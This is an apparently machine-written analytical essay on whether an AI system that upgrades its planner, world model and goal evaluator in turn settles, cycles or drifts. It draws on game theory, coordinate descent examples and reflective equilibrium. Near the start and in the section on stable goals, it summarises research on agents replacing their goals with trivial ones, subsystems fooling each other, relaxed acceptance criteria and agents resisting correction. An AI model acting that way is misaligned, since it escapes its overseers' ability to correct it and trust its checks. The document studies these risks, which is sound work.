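# Does Part-by-Part Self-Modification Settle, Cycle or Drift?

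## The question and a minimal model

In part-by-part self-modification, a system improves its components one at a time, testing each change against the components that stay fixed. Suppose an AI system has a planner, which chooses actions; a world model, which predicts their outcomes; and a goal evaluator, which grades the predicted outcomes. An automatic procedure upgrades them in rotation. It first replaces the planner with one whose plans get better grades from the current evaluator, given the current world model's predictions. It then replaces the world model with one that predicts more accurately in the situations the new planner leads to. Finally, it replaces the evaluator, perhaps with one that distinguishes more clearly between the outcomes the planner can now reach. When the rotation starts again, the test for the planner has changed because the world model and evaluator are both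 new.

Even if every modification is an improvement by the test in force at the time, the long-run outcome is still open. The system may settle on goals that no further modification changes, cycle through the same few configurations forever, or drift steadily away from what its builders first set it to do.

Two of the three parts, the planner and the world model, already have a worked-out theory. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) treats them as two players in a game. The planner maximises reward inside the learned model, while the model minimises its prediction error on data that the planner collects in the real environment. A better planner reaches new places where the model may be badly wrong, so upgrading one part can make the other work less well. The paper assumes a known, fixed reward function, but if the evaluator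 can change too, the question is also about goals.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that an agent inside its own environment, with versatile enough actuators, could in principle rewrite its own code. They worry that a highly intelligent agent might replace its goal with one that is trivial to achieve. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how an agent that keeps finding ways to improve itself could be sure of leaving its original goals intact. They add that self-modification is possible only because agents consist of parts, and that these parts can work against each other. In their example, one subsystem forms beliefs and another uses them to track its own success. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool it. One proposed safeguard is the Gödel machine,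 which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

### States, turns and scores

Write the state of the system as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_i$ is the current version of part $i$ and $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other parts. Part $i$ has a score $J_i(x_i; x_{-i})$, a number that depends on its own version and on the state of the others. A turn changes part $i$ so as to raise $J_i$ while the rest hold still, and a round is one turn for every part. The judge is whatever computes the score and accepts or rejects the change; it may be another part or a test outside the system. The simplest assumption is that each turn makes the best change available, the best response:

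$$x_i \leftarrow \arg\max_{y} J_i(y; x_{-i}),$$

and that a part already at its maximum stays as it is. In current agents built on language models the parts are the model itself, its context (prompts and memory), its tools and the architecture that connects them, which is how Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, divide them up.

Game theorists call this process best-response dynamics, with players in place of parts and payoffs in place of scores. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) draw it as a map in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*. Each state is a point, with an arrow to any other state that a part's best response would produce. A playing sequence determines which part's arrow the system follows next. A fixed point, or pure Nash equilibrium in game theory, is a state with no arrows leading out,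 so nothing would change whichever part took its turn. A cycle is a sequence of states that returns to its start and repeats, even though every change in it was approved.

With finitely many states and a fixed order of turns, the process must eventually settle or cycle. There are finitely many combinations of a state and the part whose turn it is, so some combination must recur, and from then on the process repeats itself exactly.

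Drift, unlike settling or cycling, is defined relative to a reference point, which here is the system's original objective. A copy of that objective kept where the process cannot rewrite it is called an anchor. The system drifts if it moves steadily away from the original objective while every turn passes the standard in force at the time. A drifting system may well stop eventually, at a fixed point far from where it started.

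The possible outcomes depend mostly on where the scores come from. If all parts share one score $J$, every turn that changes anything raises $J$. The system can then never return to a state it has left, because that state has a lower $J$. If there are finitely many states, the system must eventually stop changing.

If each part instead has its own score, a fixed function whose inputs are the other parts, a gain for one part may be a loss for another, and no overall quantity need rise. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that in general games, an engineer therefore has no single function to monitor for progress.

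In the remaining case, the score is one of the parts that change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between ordinary learning, which updates memory, skills or parameters under a fixed rule, and recursive self-improvement, which can also change the process that produces later updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement mechanism may relax its own acceptance criteria. A guarantee for the old mechanism therefore has to be checked again for the new one.

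One can still formally write this case as a set of unchanging functions by treating the evaluator's contents as another input, but a rising score then gives no information about the original objective. Suppose the evaluator holds a target $T$ and the planner delivers performance $p$. The planner's score is $-(p-T)^2 - 2p$, which rewards closeness to the target and penalizes effort, and it peaks at $p = T - 1$. The evaluator's score is $-(T-p)^2$, which peaks when the target equals performance. From a target of 100, the planner delivers 99, the evaluator lowers the target to 99, the planner delivers 98, and so on, until the target is 50 after fifty rounds. Each step raises the score used to judge it, but the process has no fixed point, because performance would have to equal the target and also be one below it.

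### Two parts with one bit each

Two parts with one bit each are enough to show the contrast between a shared score and opposed scores. This system has four states. Suppose both parts score 1 when the bits match and 0 when they differ. From (0,1), if part 1 moves first, it flips its bit and the system stops at (1,1). If part 2 moves first, the system stops at (0,0). The system always settles within one turn, and the starting state and the order of turns determine which of the two fixed points it reaches.

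Now change one score. Part 1 still scores 1 for a match, but part 2 scores 1 for a difference.

| State before | Part that changes | Its score | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | part 2 | 0 → 1 | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | part 1 | 0 → 1 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | part 2 | 0 → 1 | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | part 1 | 0 → 1 | (0,0) |

After four turns the system is back where it began. Each turn raised one part's score by as much as the scores allow and lowered the other part's score by the same amount. The system has no fixed point, because in any state one of the two scores is 0 and flipping one bit would raise it.

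Both toys are typical of their kind. In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) study two players with $n$ options each and random payoffs, combining known formulas for the number of fixed points with new results on cycles. When the two players have identical payoffs, every path ends at a fixed point, and the expected number of fixed points is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or a little over five when $n$ is ten. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the expected number is $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$, or about 0.0001 when $n$ is ten, so nearly every such game can only cycle. When the payoffs are independent, the expected number is one for any $n$. In the last two cases, the longest cycle grows roughly as the square root of $n$.

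Designers don't choose the payoffs for a planner and a world model at random, and partial agreement between the two scores may make settling much more likely. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for games in which each payoff is common to both players with some probability and independent otherwise. In large games of this kind, best responses almost always reach a fixed point if that probability is above zero.

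### The order of turns

So far the parts have changed one at a time. If they change all at once, each responding to the other's old version, the matching toy no longer has to settle. From (0,1) part 1 switches to 1 and part 2 switches to 0, which gives (1,0), and the next step takes them back. The score is shared and the system still oscillates, because the argument that $J$ must rise assumed that everything else held still during a turn. Networks of many such parts behave alike. Goles and Martinez proved, as *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) recounts, that coordination games with simultaneous updates end in a cycle of length at most two. (The opposed toy is indifferent to the change. In each of its states only one part has anything to gain, so simultaneous updating runs through the same four states.)

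Real systems may mix the two regimes, with some parts changing together and others alone. In *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015) allow any schedule in which every part always gets another turn eventually. They prove that if best responses are unique and the system has two or more fixed points, there is a starting state and such a schedule from which the system never settles. The proof builds the schedule step by step so that the final outcome is never determined. This is a worst-case result, in which an adversary picks the schedule. The matching toy meets the theorem's conditions but settles at once under strict turn-taking.

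Even when only one part changes at a time, the order can matter. Heinrich and colleagues compare a fixed rotation with a random order, in which the next part is drawn at random. Under a shared score, the order affects at most which fixed point the system reaches. With two parts, the order also makes little difference, because a second turn in a row for the same part changes nothing, so a random order is equivalent to alternation with pauses. When both parts have $m$ options and independent random scores, the chance of reaching a fixed point is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ under either order, or 18 per cent for a hundred options.

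With three or more parts, a fixed rotation and a random order can lead to opposite outcomes. Heinrich and his co-authors give an example with three players and two actions each, where a fixed rotation cycles through four states forever even though the game has a fixed point, while a random order is certain to reach that point. As random games get larger, the share in which a fixed rotation settles tends to zero. Among those that have a fixed point, the share in which a random order reaches one tends to 100%. This is because a rotation that has entered a loop repeats it, while a random order eventually gives a turn to a part whose arrow leads out of the loop.

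The planner, world model and evaluator are three parts in strict rotation, the arrangement most prone to getting stuck. Shuffling the order would be a simple precaution, but it cannot help where no fixed point exists. The theorem again applies to independent random scores, which designed components are unlikely to have.

### Last iterate and time average

The average of a system's states can converge even if the system keeps cycling. In the opposed toy, each bit spends half its time at 0 and half at 1, so the average of all past states tends to (½, ½). If each part could choose its bit by flipping a fair coin at each use, that point would be a fixed point, because neither part could do better than an even chance. The time average therefore converges to an equilibrium while the last iterate, the system's current state, keeps cycling. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate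 to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, stress that convergence of the average does not imply convergence of the last iterate, which is what the players play.

Even the time average converges reliably only for short cycles. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the others' past moves. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) write in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that if play follows a stable cycle of four states, the shortest possible, the time average converges to equilibrium. For longer cycles in two-player games whose equilibrium mixes all the options, they cite a proof by Krishna and Sjöström that the average does not converge.

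For a self-modifying system, the last iterate is usually the one that matters, because the current version of the evaluator grades new plans. If that version is wrong, it doesn't help that earlier versions were right on average. The average matters only if the builders deploy it, for instance by letting past versions vote.

### A stable goal and a good one

A system may settle in a state that is worse than another it could reach. In a variant of the matching toy, both parts score 2 at (1,1), 1 at (0,0) and 0 when the bits differ. At (0,0), either part would lower its score by changing alone, so neither changes on its turn, and the system stays at half the score it could have. To reach (1,1), both parts would have to change at the same time.

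Something similar can happen to a planner and a world model. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that at an approximate fixed point, the planner's shortfall from the best possible planner is at most, up to constant factors, the sum of three errors: how far the planner is from optimal inside the model, how badly the model predicts where the present planner goes, and how badly it predicts where the best planner would go. More computing and data shrink the first two errors. The third can persist because the model learns only from places the present planner visits. The first two errors can therefore be zero while the planner follows a mediocre plan and never collects data about the better one.

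The same holds for goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that a certain kind of agent will leave its utility function alone, but they grant that this is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". Such an agent would also resist designers who tried to correct it. Departing from the original objective can be an improvement. An evaluator that starts out grading the wrong thing has to change before it can grade the right one, and an anchor that blocked all drift would also block that change.

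## When every part answers to one score

The simplest way to make a part-by-part process settle is to judge every change by the same score. For example, an engineer might keep a new planner, world model or evaluator only if it raises the whole system's result on one fixed benchmark. Mathematicians call this method block coordinate descent and have studied it for decades. A system with finitely many states has to stop, but it may stop far short of the best state. If the parts can vary continuously, the system may also keep moving forever, in steps that don't shrink to zero, while its score approaches a limit.

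### Block coordinate descent step by step

Optimisers usually minimise, so this section replaces the shared score $J$ with a cost $f = -J$, and an improvement is a change that lowers $f$. The method splits the variables into blocks $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one for each part. At each turn it picks a block $i$, holds the others fixed, and replaces $x_i$ with a value that lowers $f$. In the exact version, that value is the best response, here the one with the lowest cost. The method then picks another block, and stops when a full round changes nothing or less than some tolerance.

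*A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2017) takes $f(x,y) = 7x^2 + 6xy + 8y^2$ and starts at $(8, -6)$, where $f$ is 448. For a given $y$, $f$ is lowest at $x = -3y/7$, and for a given $x$, it is lowest at $y = -3x/8$. The first turn moves $x$ from 8 to 2.57 and cuts $f$ to 242. The second moves $y$ from −6 to −0.96 and cuts $f$ to 39. From then on, each round multiplies both numbers by 9/56, and after three rounds $f$ is about 0.03, close to its minimum of 0 at the origin. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit statistical models with hidden variables, is essentially the same procedure with two blocks.

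The next block can be chosen by a fixed rotation, a random draw or a greedy rule that picks the block expected to bring the largest improvement. Kamri, Glineur and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Worst-Case Analysis of Cyclic Block Coordinate Descent type Algorithms* that the greedy rule typically needs the slope of $f$ in every direction, which takes a lot of computation, so researchers have mostly studied the other two. Each turn may also move the block one step downhill instead of computing the exact best response.

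### Why a finite system must stop

Suppose a system has $N$ possible states, all its parts share the score $J$, and a part changes on its turn only if that strictly increases $J$. Then the system changes at most $N - 1$ times.

Every change raises $J$, so the system never returns to a state it has left. It therefore visits at most $N$ states and changes at most $N - 1$ times. If every part keeps getting turns, and each turn finds an improvement whenever one exists, the last state the system visits is a fixed point.

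The proof doesn't require parts to choose best responses or take turns in any particular order. It does require each change to strictly raise the score, because a part that may switch between two versions with equal scores can do so forever. The score must also be exact. A benchmark run on a random sample of tasks gives a noisy estimate of $J$, so the judge will sometimes accept a change that lowers the true score, and the system can then return to an earlier state.

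The bound can be very large. Thirty parts with one bit each have about a billion joint states. A Gray code lists all of them so that each differs from the next in a single bit. If $J$ rises along such a list and the parts take turns in the order it requires, the system passes through every state before it stops, and every turn is a best response.

The same argument covers potential games, where each part has its own score but any change a part makes to raise that score also raises one common function. It also appears in formal models of reflective equilibrium, where principles and judgements are adjusted in turn to fit each other.

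### Stopping short of the best state

As in the variant of the matching toy, a fixed point may be far from the best state. Shi and colleagues recount an example by Warga with two parts, each a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,y) = |x-y| - \min(x,y).$$

The first term raises the cost when the parts differ, and the second lowers it when both are large. The cost is 0 at $(0,0)$ and −1 at $(1,1)$. From $(0,0)$, raising $x$ alone to $t$ leaves the smaller number at 0 and adds a difference of $t$, so the cost rises to $t$. The same holds for $y$, so the system is stuck at $(0,0)$ if the parts change one at a time.

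Every other state with $x = y$ is stuck too. The first part to move copies the other's value, and nothing changes after that. From $(0.9, 0.2)$, the system stops at $(0.2, 0.2)$ with cost −0.2 if $x$ moves first, and at $(0.9, 0.9)$ with cost −0.9 if $y$ moves first. A planner and a world model that exchange data in a common format are in a similar position, because a better format helps only if both switch to it.

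Whether a system gets stuck can depend on how its designers divide it into parts. Shi and colleagues start with the function $|x| + 2|y|$, which can be minimised in two turns, one for each variable, and rotate it. The method still finds the minimum after a rotation by 18 degrees, but after a rotation by 45 degrees every state with $x = y$ is stuck, although only the origin is optimal. The landscape keeps the same shape, and the rotation changes only the directions in which a single part can move across it.

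All these functions have kinks. The trouble goes away if $f$ is differentiable and convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. When no part can lower a differentiable $f$ alone, its slope is zero along every part's direction and therefore zero in all directions. For a convex function, that happens only at a global minimum. (This assumes that the parts can move freely. Separate limits on each part do no harm, but a limit on several parts jointly can bring the problem back.)

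### Powell's tour of six corners

With continuously varying parts, the counting argument fails. A strictly improving system still cannot return to a state it has left, but it never runs out of new ones. Powell (1973), in *On search directions for minimization algorithms*, gave the classic example of what can go wrong. In the form printed by Wright (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, it has three parts, each a single number:

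$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = -(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} (|x_i| - 1)_+^2 .$$

The subscript + means that a negative bracket counts as zero, so the last term penalises a part only when it is outside the range −1 to 1. The best response for part 1 depends on the sum of the other two, $s = x_2 + x_3$. The best $x_1$ is $1 + s/2$ if $s$ is positive and $-(1 + |s|/2)$ if $s$ is negative. The other parts follow the same rule.

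The run starts at $(-1-e,\ 1+e/2,\ -1-e/4)$ for some small positive $e$, and the parts take turns moving in a fixed order. With $e = 0.64$, it begins as follows.

| Turn | Part that changes | State after the turn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | (−1.64, 1.32, −1.16) | 2.331 |
| 1 | part 1 | (1.08, 1.32, −1.16) | 1.493 |
| 2 | part 2 | (1.08, −1.04, −1.16) | 1.203 |
| 3 | part 3 | (1.08, −1.04, 1.02) | 1.091 |
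| 4 | part 1 | (−1.01, −1.04, 1.02) | 1.043 |
| 5 | part 2 | (−1.01, 1.005, 1.02) | 1.021 |
| 6 | part 3 | (−1.01, 1.005, −1.0025) | 1.010 |

After six turns the system is back near the corner of the cube where it began, with $e$ replaced by $e/64$. It has passed close to all six corners with mixed signs, and it repeats this cycle forever, each time closer to the corners. The score being minimized falls at every turn and tends to 1. The score is −3 at the two corners the system never comes near, $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1)$.

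Wright calls those two corners minimisers, which is true if the parts must stay between −1 and 1. Without such limits the formula has no minimum, because along the line $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = t$ with $t$ above 1 it equals $3 - 6t$, which decreases without bound. If the parts may range from −2 to 2, which contains the whole tour, the minimum is −9, at $(2,2,2)$ and $(-2,-2,-2)$. The rest of this discussion assumes that range.

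The rotation fails because of the order in which the parts take turns. At each corner on the tour, two parts have one sign and the odd part has the other. The odd part could bring the cost to −3 or below in a single turn by switching sign, but it is always second in line. The part ahead of it first switches to match the odd part's sign, which lowers the cost slightly and makes a different part the odd one.

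The gain is tiny because the crossing part's position barely affects the score. At the limiting corner $(-1,1,-1)$, parts 2 and 3 sum to exactly zero, so part 1 does equally well anywhere between −1 and 1 and has no unique best response. On the tour, the parts lie slightly beyond the corner, and this small excess always makes the far end the best response.

In this example the tour is fragile. Under a random order, each draw has a one-in-three chance of picking the odd part, so on average the tour lasts three draws. A small change to the starting point also ends it. Let $d_k$ be the distance by which the part that moved at turn $k$ overshoots its corner. The best-response rule gives

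$$d_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{k-1} - d_k),$$

whose solutions combine a term that halves at every turn with a term that keeps its size and alternates in sign. Powell's starting point contains only the halving term. Any other starting point nearby contains some of the alternating term, which eventually outweighs the rest and makes a part stay on its side when it should have crossed. If part 3 starts at −1.17 instead of −1.16, this happens at turn 5. At turn 6 the odd part finally moves, and the cost drops to about −4.

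Noise can't be relied on to stop cycling in every case. Amaral, Andreani and colleagues (2021) mention in *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* that one of Powell's examples keeps cycling under small perturbations.

### A score that settles while the state does not

Powell's function is not convex and has three parts. In *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) proved that the state can fail to converge even when the function is convex and smooth and has only two parts. For any $k \geq 2$, they construct a $k$ times continuously differentiable convex function of two variables, and a starting point from which alternating exact minimisation stays in a bounded region but never converges to a single state.

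They build the function from its level curves, the lines of equal cost. They start with nested polygons that shrink onto the square with corners $(\pm\tfrac14, \pm\tfrac14)$, each rotated a quarter turn from the one before. They then prove that some smooth convex function has level curves that pass through the polygons' vertices in prescribed directions. Near one corner of each polygon, the curve runs parallel to the axis along which the current part moves, so the best response stops there. The other part then moves the system to the next corner of the square, about half a unit away. These steps do not shrink as the polygons approach the square.

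Every state inside the limiting square has the same score, which is the best possible. The score therefore converges to that value, while the state keeps moving around the four corners. Each best response along the way is unique, and ties appear only in the limit, as in Powell's example.

Moving among the corners forever doesn't lower the shared score, because all the corners are equally good. The movement would matter to anyone who needs the system itself to be stable, for instance because other software depends on its current version. An engineer who watched only the benchmark would see the score level off and could easily conclude that the system had stopped changing.

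### What makes the state settle

One remedy is to exclude ties, so that the minimum along each part's direction is unique from every state. Wright cites a theorem by Bertsekas that, under this condition, any state a fixed rotation keeps coming back to is stationary, with no slope in any direction. The theorem requires the function to be smooth but not convex. Powell's function fails the uniqueness condition at the corners, and the function of Bolte and Pauwels fails it on the square. Warga's function meets it everywhere, but the rotation still gets stuck because the function has a kink.

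Uniqueness is a property of the score, which the designer may not be free to choose. The acceptance test is easier to change. In Powell's run, turn 6 moves part 3 by more than 2 units and lowers the cost by only 0.011. A judge could refuse such a trade. Birgin and Martínez (2021), in *Block Coordinate Descent for smooth nonconvex constrained minimization*, accept a change only if

$$f(\text{new}) \leq f(\text{old}) - \alpha\,\|\text{new} - \text{old}\|^2$$

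for a fixed positive $\alpha$. This is a sufficient-decrease condition, under which a long move has to earn a large improvement.

The condition yields a continuous version of the finite-state argument. Every accepted step longer than $\varepsilon$ lowers the cost by more than $\alpha\varepsilon^2$. If the cost starts at $f(x^0)$ and cannot go below $f_{\text{low}}$, there can be at most

$$\frac{f(x^0) - f_{\text{low}}}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

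such steps. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, so the steps must shrink to zero, and a tour between distant corners is impossible.

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the first four turns of Powell's run pass the test. Turn 5 would move part 2 by 2.045, which requires a gain of 0.042, but the gain is only 0.022. If the judge rejects the move, part 3 goes next, while parts 1 and 2 are both near −1. Part 3 becomes negative too, and the score being minimized falls from 1.04 to −4.15. The formula allows 283 steps longer than 2 here, and the run makes five. Weakening the test only delays the escape. Each halving of $\alpha$ extends the tour by about one turn, so it lasts 17 turns when $\alpha$ is one millionth.

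If a part's best response is too far away, rejection alone can miss a smaller change that would pass. Birgin and Martínez therefore have the algorithm try again after each rejection with a penalty on distance, doubling the penalty until a change passes. They prove that a limited number of doublings is enough if the slopes of $f$ do not change too abruptly.

Amaral and colleagues study tests that raise the step length to a higher power. In their version of Powell's example, the steps are shorter than one unit, so a higher power weakens the test and lengthens the tour. They also observe that in Powell's example each part is at its optimum right after its turn, but the parts are never all at an optimum at once. A system can therefore pass every check on the part it has just changed and still be far from a fixed point.

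A designer can also build the charge for moving into the score from the start. In the proximal update, which Shi and colleagues describe, a turn minimises

$$f(y, x_{-i}) + \frac{1}{2a}\,\|y - x_i\|^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ is the part's current version and $a$ is a positive constant. Staying put is always an option and costs nothing extra, so any move the part makes must lower $f$ by at least the charge. Sufficient decrease then follows automatically, with $\alpha = 1/(2a)$. The charge also breaks ties in favour of the current version. Shi and colleagues report that proximal updates converge on Powell's example, which again requires limits on the range of the parts. They do not help with the kinked functions, where moving was already unattractive.

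Even when the steps shrink to zero, the state need not converge. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have squares that sum to about 1.64, so if each step lowers the score in proportion to its squared length, the total fall is finite. But the total length of the steps is infinite, so the state could wander forever, more and more slowly.

The usual assumption for ruling this out is the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property. It requires an increasing rescaling $\varphi$ of the cost that is zero at the limiting value and keeps the slope of $\varphi(f(x))$ above a fixed positive number as the state approaches the limit. For example, the slope of $f(x) = x^2$ shrinks to zero near the minimum, but the slope of its square root, $|x|$, stays at 1 until the minimum is reached. Combined with sufficient decrease and some control over the slope after each step, the property bounds the total distance the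 state can travel, so the state must converge.

Functions built piecewise from polynomials have the property. Powell's function is one of them, so the property alone does not prevent cycling. His example still cycles because exact minimisation lacks sufficient decrease. Bolte and Pauwels prove with a separate example that smooth convex functions can lack the property, and Peng and Vidal (2023), in *Block Coordinate Descent on Smooth Manifolds*, warn that it may be hard to verify. When the property does hold, it can also give convergence rates. *Convergence Rates for the Alternating Minimization Algorithm* (2026) covers two blocks and a cost that may be neither smooth nor convex. Under a version of the property and some further assumptions, the states converge to a critical point, the analogue of a stationary state for functions with kinks. If the cost rises from that point more steeply than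 a parabola, the remaining gap in cost shrinks by an ever larger factor.

### How long settling takes

For smooth convex functions, Wright proves a rate for the random order. Let $L$ bound how fast the slope along any one part's direction can change, and let $R$ bound the distance from the minimisers to any state with a cost no higher than the starting cost. After $k$ turns, with the part drawn uniformly from $n$ each time, the expected gap between the current cost and the minimum is at most

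$$\frac{2nLR^2}{k}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. A turn for part $i$ lowers the cost by at least the squared slope in its direction divided by $2L$. Averaged over the random choice of part, the expected fall is at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/(2nL)$, where $\nabla f$ is the slope in all directions together. Convexity implies that the gap is at most $R\,\|\nabla f\|$, so a large gap means a steep slope and fast progress. If $g_k$ is the expected gap after $k$ turns, these facts combine to give

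$$g_k - g_{k+1} \geq \frac{g_k^2}{2nLR^2}.$$

So $1/g_k$ grows by at least $1/(2nLR^2)$ per turn, which gives the bound. The bound holds for both exact best responses and single downhill steps.

With three parts and $L = R = 1$, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.01 after 600 turns. The guarantee is much better if $f$ curves upwards by at least some amount $\sigma$ in every direction, because each turn then multiplies the expected gap by at most $1 - \sigma/(nL)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the expected gap falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 136 turns.

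The factor $n$ comes from changing one part at a time. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes the random-order method as ordinary gradient descent, which moves all the variables together, with the constant $L$ made $n$ times larger. If changing one part takes an $n$th of the work of a full step, the random-order method may need no more work overall than gradient descent.

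Fixed rotations are harder to analyse, because no averaging connects the slope for one part with the slope for the whole. A bound by Beck and Tetruashvili grows with the cube of the number of blocks. Kamri and colleagues computed worst cases numerically and obtained a bound that grows only in proportion to that number. They also proved that, with $p$ blocks, the worst-case error after $K$ rounds is at least $p$ times that of full gradient descent after $pK$ steps. The worst-case error of gradient descent falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so in the worst case a round of turns achieves about as much as one full step. This result contradicts an earlier published bound, which they conclude is false. In their numerical comparison, an accelerated method with random order had a better expected worst case than the same method under any fixed sequence of blocks.

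For some scores, the order in which the parts update hardly matters. *On the Complexity of Finding Fixed Points for Set-Valued Contractions* (2026) treats quadratic costs with a single minimiser. Even if the parts update in a different order each round, chosen to do the most harm, the error shrinks geometrically, at a single rate that holds for all such sequences. Jaggard and colleagues' theorem that an adversarial schedule can keep a system from ever settling doesn't apply here, because it requires at least two fixed points and there is only one.

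Gladin and Ibodova (2026), in *Boundary Geometry and Global Rates of Cyclic Coordinate Descent for SVM Duals*, allow several minimisers and limit the range of each part. For convex quadratic costs, they prove that minimising the cost exactly over each part in a fixed rotation still converges, and they bound the rate. They also show that the strength of the interactions between parts does not determine the speed of convergence. They construct a family of two-part problems with identical interactions in which the worst-case progress per round approaches zero as the margin between the solution and the boundary vanishes.

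An engineer also cannot tell from a proof of convergence when to stop. In *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees*, Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025) prove that no program can always halt the process once the state is within a chosen distance of a minimiser, even for some simple piecewise linear functions that are convex in each variable separately. One obstacle is a tie like Powell's, where the best response jumps from one end of its range to the other as a sum changes sign. The program must decide whether that sum is positive, negative or exactly zero, and it cannot always do so from finite approximations. In another of their examples, the process always converges to minimisers that no program can compute to a guaranteed accuracy, although the function has other minimisers that a program could compute. The function's minimum value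 is always computable, and so is the minimiser when there is only one.

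## Principles and judgements adjusted to each other

A shared score can also govern how values are revised. The usual method in moral philosophy is to adjust general principles and particular judgements to each other in turn until they agree. Nelson Goodman proposed this for the rules of logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named the end state "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

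Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives the example of someone who believes that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. The person can look for another principle, or keep this one and give up the second judgement.

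As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a narrow equilibrium fits principles to the initial judgements with only minor corrections. A wide equilibrium, which Rawls favoured, is reached by also considering rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields. Any judgement may then change, and Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points".

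### Two parts and one score

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the narrow version into a model that a computer can run. The topic is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, with a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. The commitments $C$ are the sentences a person accepts. They may not include both a sentence and its negation, but they may still conflict once the arguments are applied. The theory $T$ is a set of principles from the same pool, and it must be free of both kinds of conflict. Its content $\overline{T}$ is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

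Both parts answer to one score, the achievement function:

$$Z(C,T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0).$$

The weights $\alpha$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $C_0$ is the set of initial commitments. The pool contains $N$ sentences, not counting negations. The three terms are as follows.

- Account, $A = 1 - (a/N)^2$, measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The mismatch $a$ grows by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view.
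- Systematicity, $S = 1 - \big((|T|-1)/|\overline{T}|\big)^2$, rewards theories that derive much from few principles. A theory with a single principle always gets the full mark of 1.
- Faithfulness, $F = 1 - (f/N)^2$, counts in $f$ the initial commitments that the person has since dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

When updating the theory $T$, the model holds the commitments $C$ fixed and picks the consistent theory with the highest $Z$. When updating $C$, it holds $T$ fixed and picks the best set of commitments. It stops when a full round changes neither. In the trolley example, with the weights Freivogel uses, it adopts the principle and drops the judgement about diverting the trolley.

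### A run with seven sentences

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven abstract sentences. Sentence $s_1$ implies $s_3$, $s_4$, $s_5$ and $\neg s_6$, while $s_2$ implies $s_5$, $s_6$, $s_7$ and $\neg s_4$, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ cannot both be true. They give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.1. In their third case, the person starts out accepting $s_3$ to $s_7$. These sentences are consistent with each other, but no single principle implies them all.

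| Turn | Part revised | Principles | Commitments | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theory | $s_2, s_3$ | $s_3, s_4, s_5, s_6, s_7$ | 0.9705 |
| 2 | commitments | $s_2, s_3$ | $\neg s_1, s_2, s_3, \neg s_4, s_5, s_6, s_7$ | 0.9867 |
| 3 | theory | $s_2$ | $\neg s_1, s_2, s_3, \neg s_4, s_5, s_6, s_7$ | 0.9908 |
| 4 | commitments | $s_2$ | $\neg s_1, s_2, \neg s_4, s_5, s_6, s_7$ | 0.9918 |

The first theory accounts for every commitment except $s_4$, which it contradicts. On turn 2 the person reverses $s_4$ to match the theory and accepts everything else that follows from it. The theory now fits the commitments perfectly, but the process continues. Dropping $s_3$ as a principle raises systematicity by 0.011 and lowers account by 0.007, so the person drops it. $s_3$ is then still a commitment, but no principle supports it. Giving up that commitment restores the 0.007 in account and lowers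 faithfulness by 0.006, so the person gives it up too. The next round changes nothing.

The final state is a global optimum, meaning that no other pair of commitments and theory has a higher $Z$. Its commitments are also exactly the content of its theory, and Beisbart and colleagues call a state that meets both conditions a full equilibrium.

In turn 1, the theory with principles $s_1$ and $s_7$ tied with the one with $s_2$ and $s_3$. When options tie for best, the model keeps the current version if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. If the draw had gone the other way, the same steps in mirror image would have led to a state that affirms $s_1$ and rejects $s_2$, with the same final $Z$. So the same person, starting from the same judgements, can end up with either of two incompatible theories.

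### Why it stops, and where

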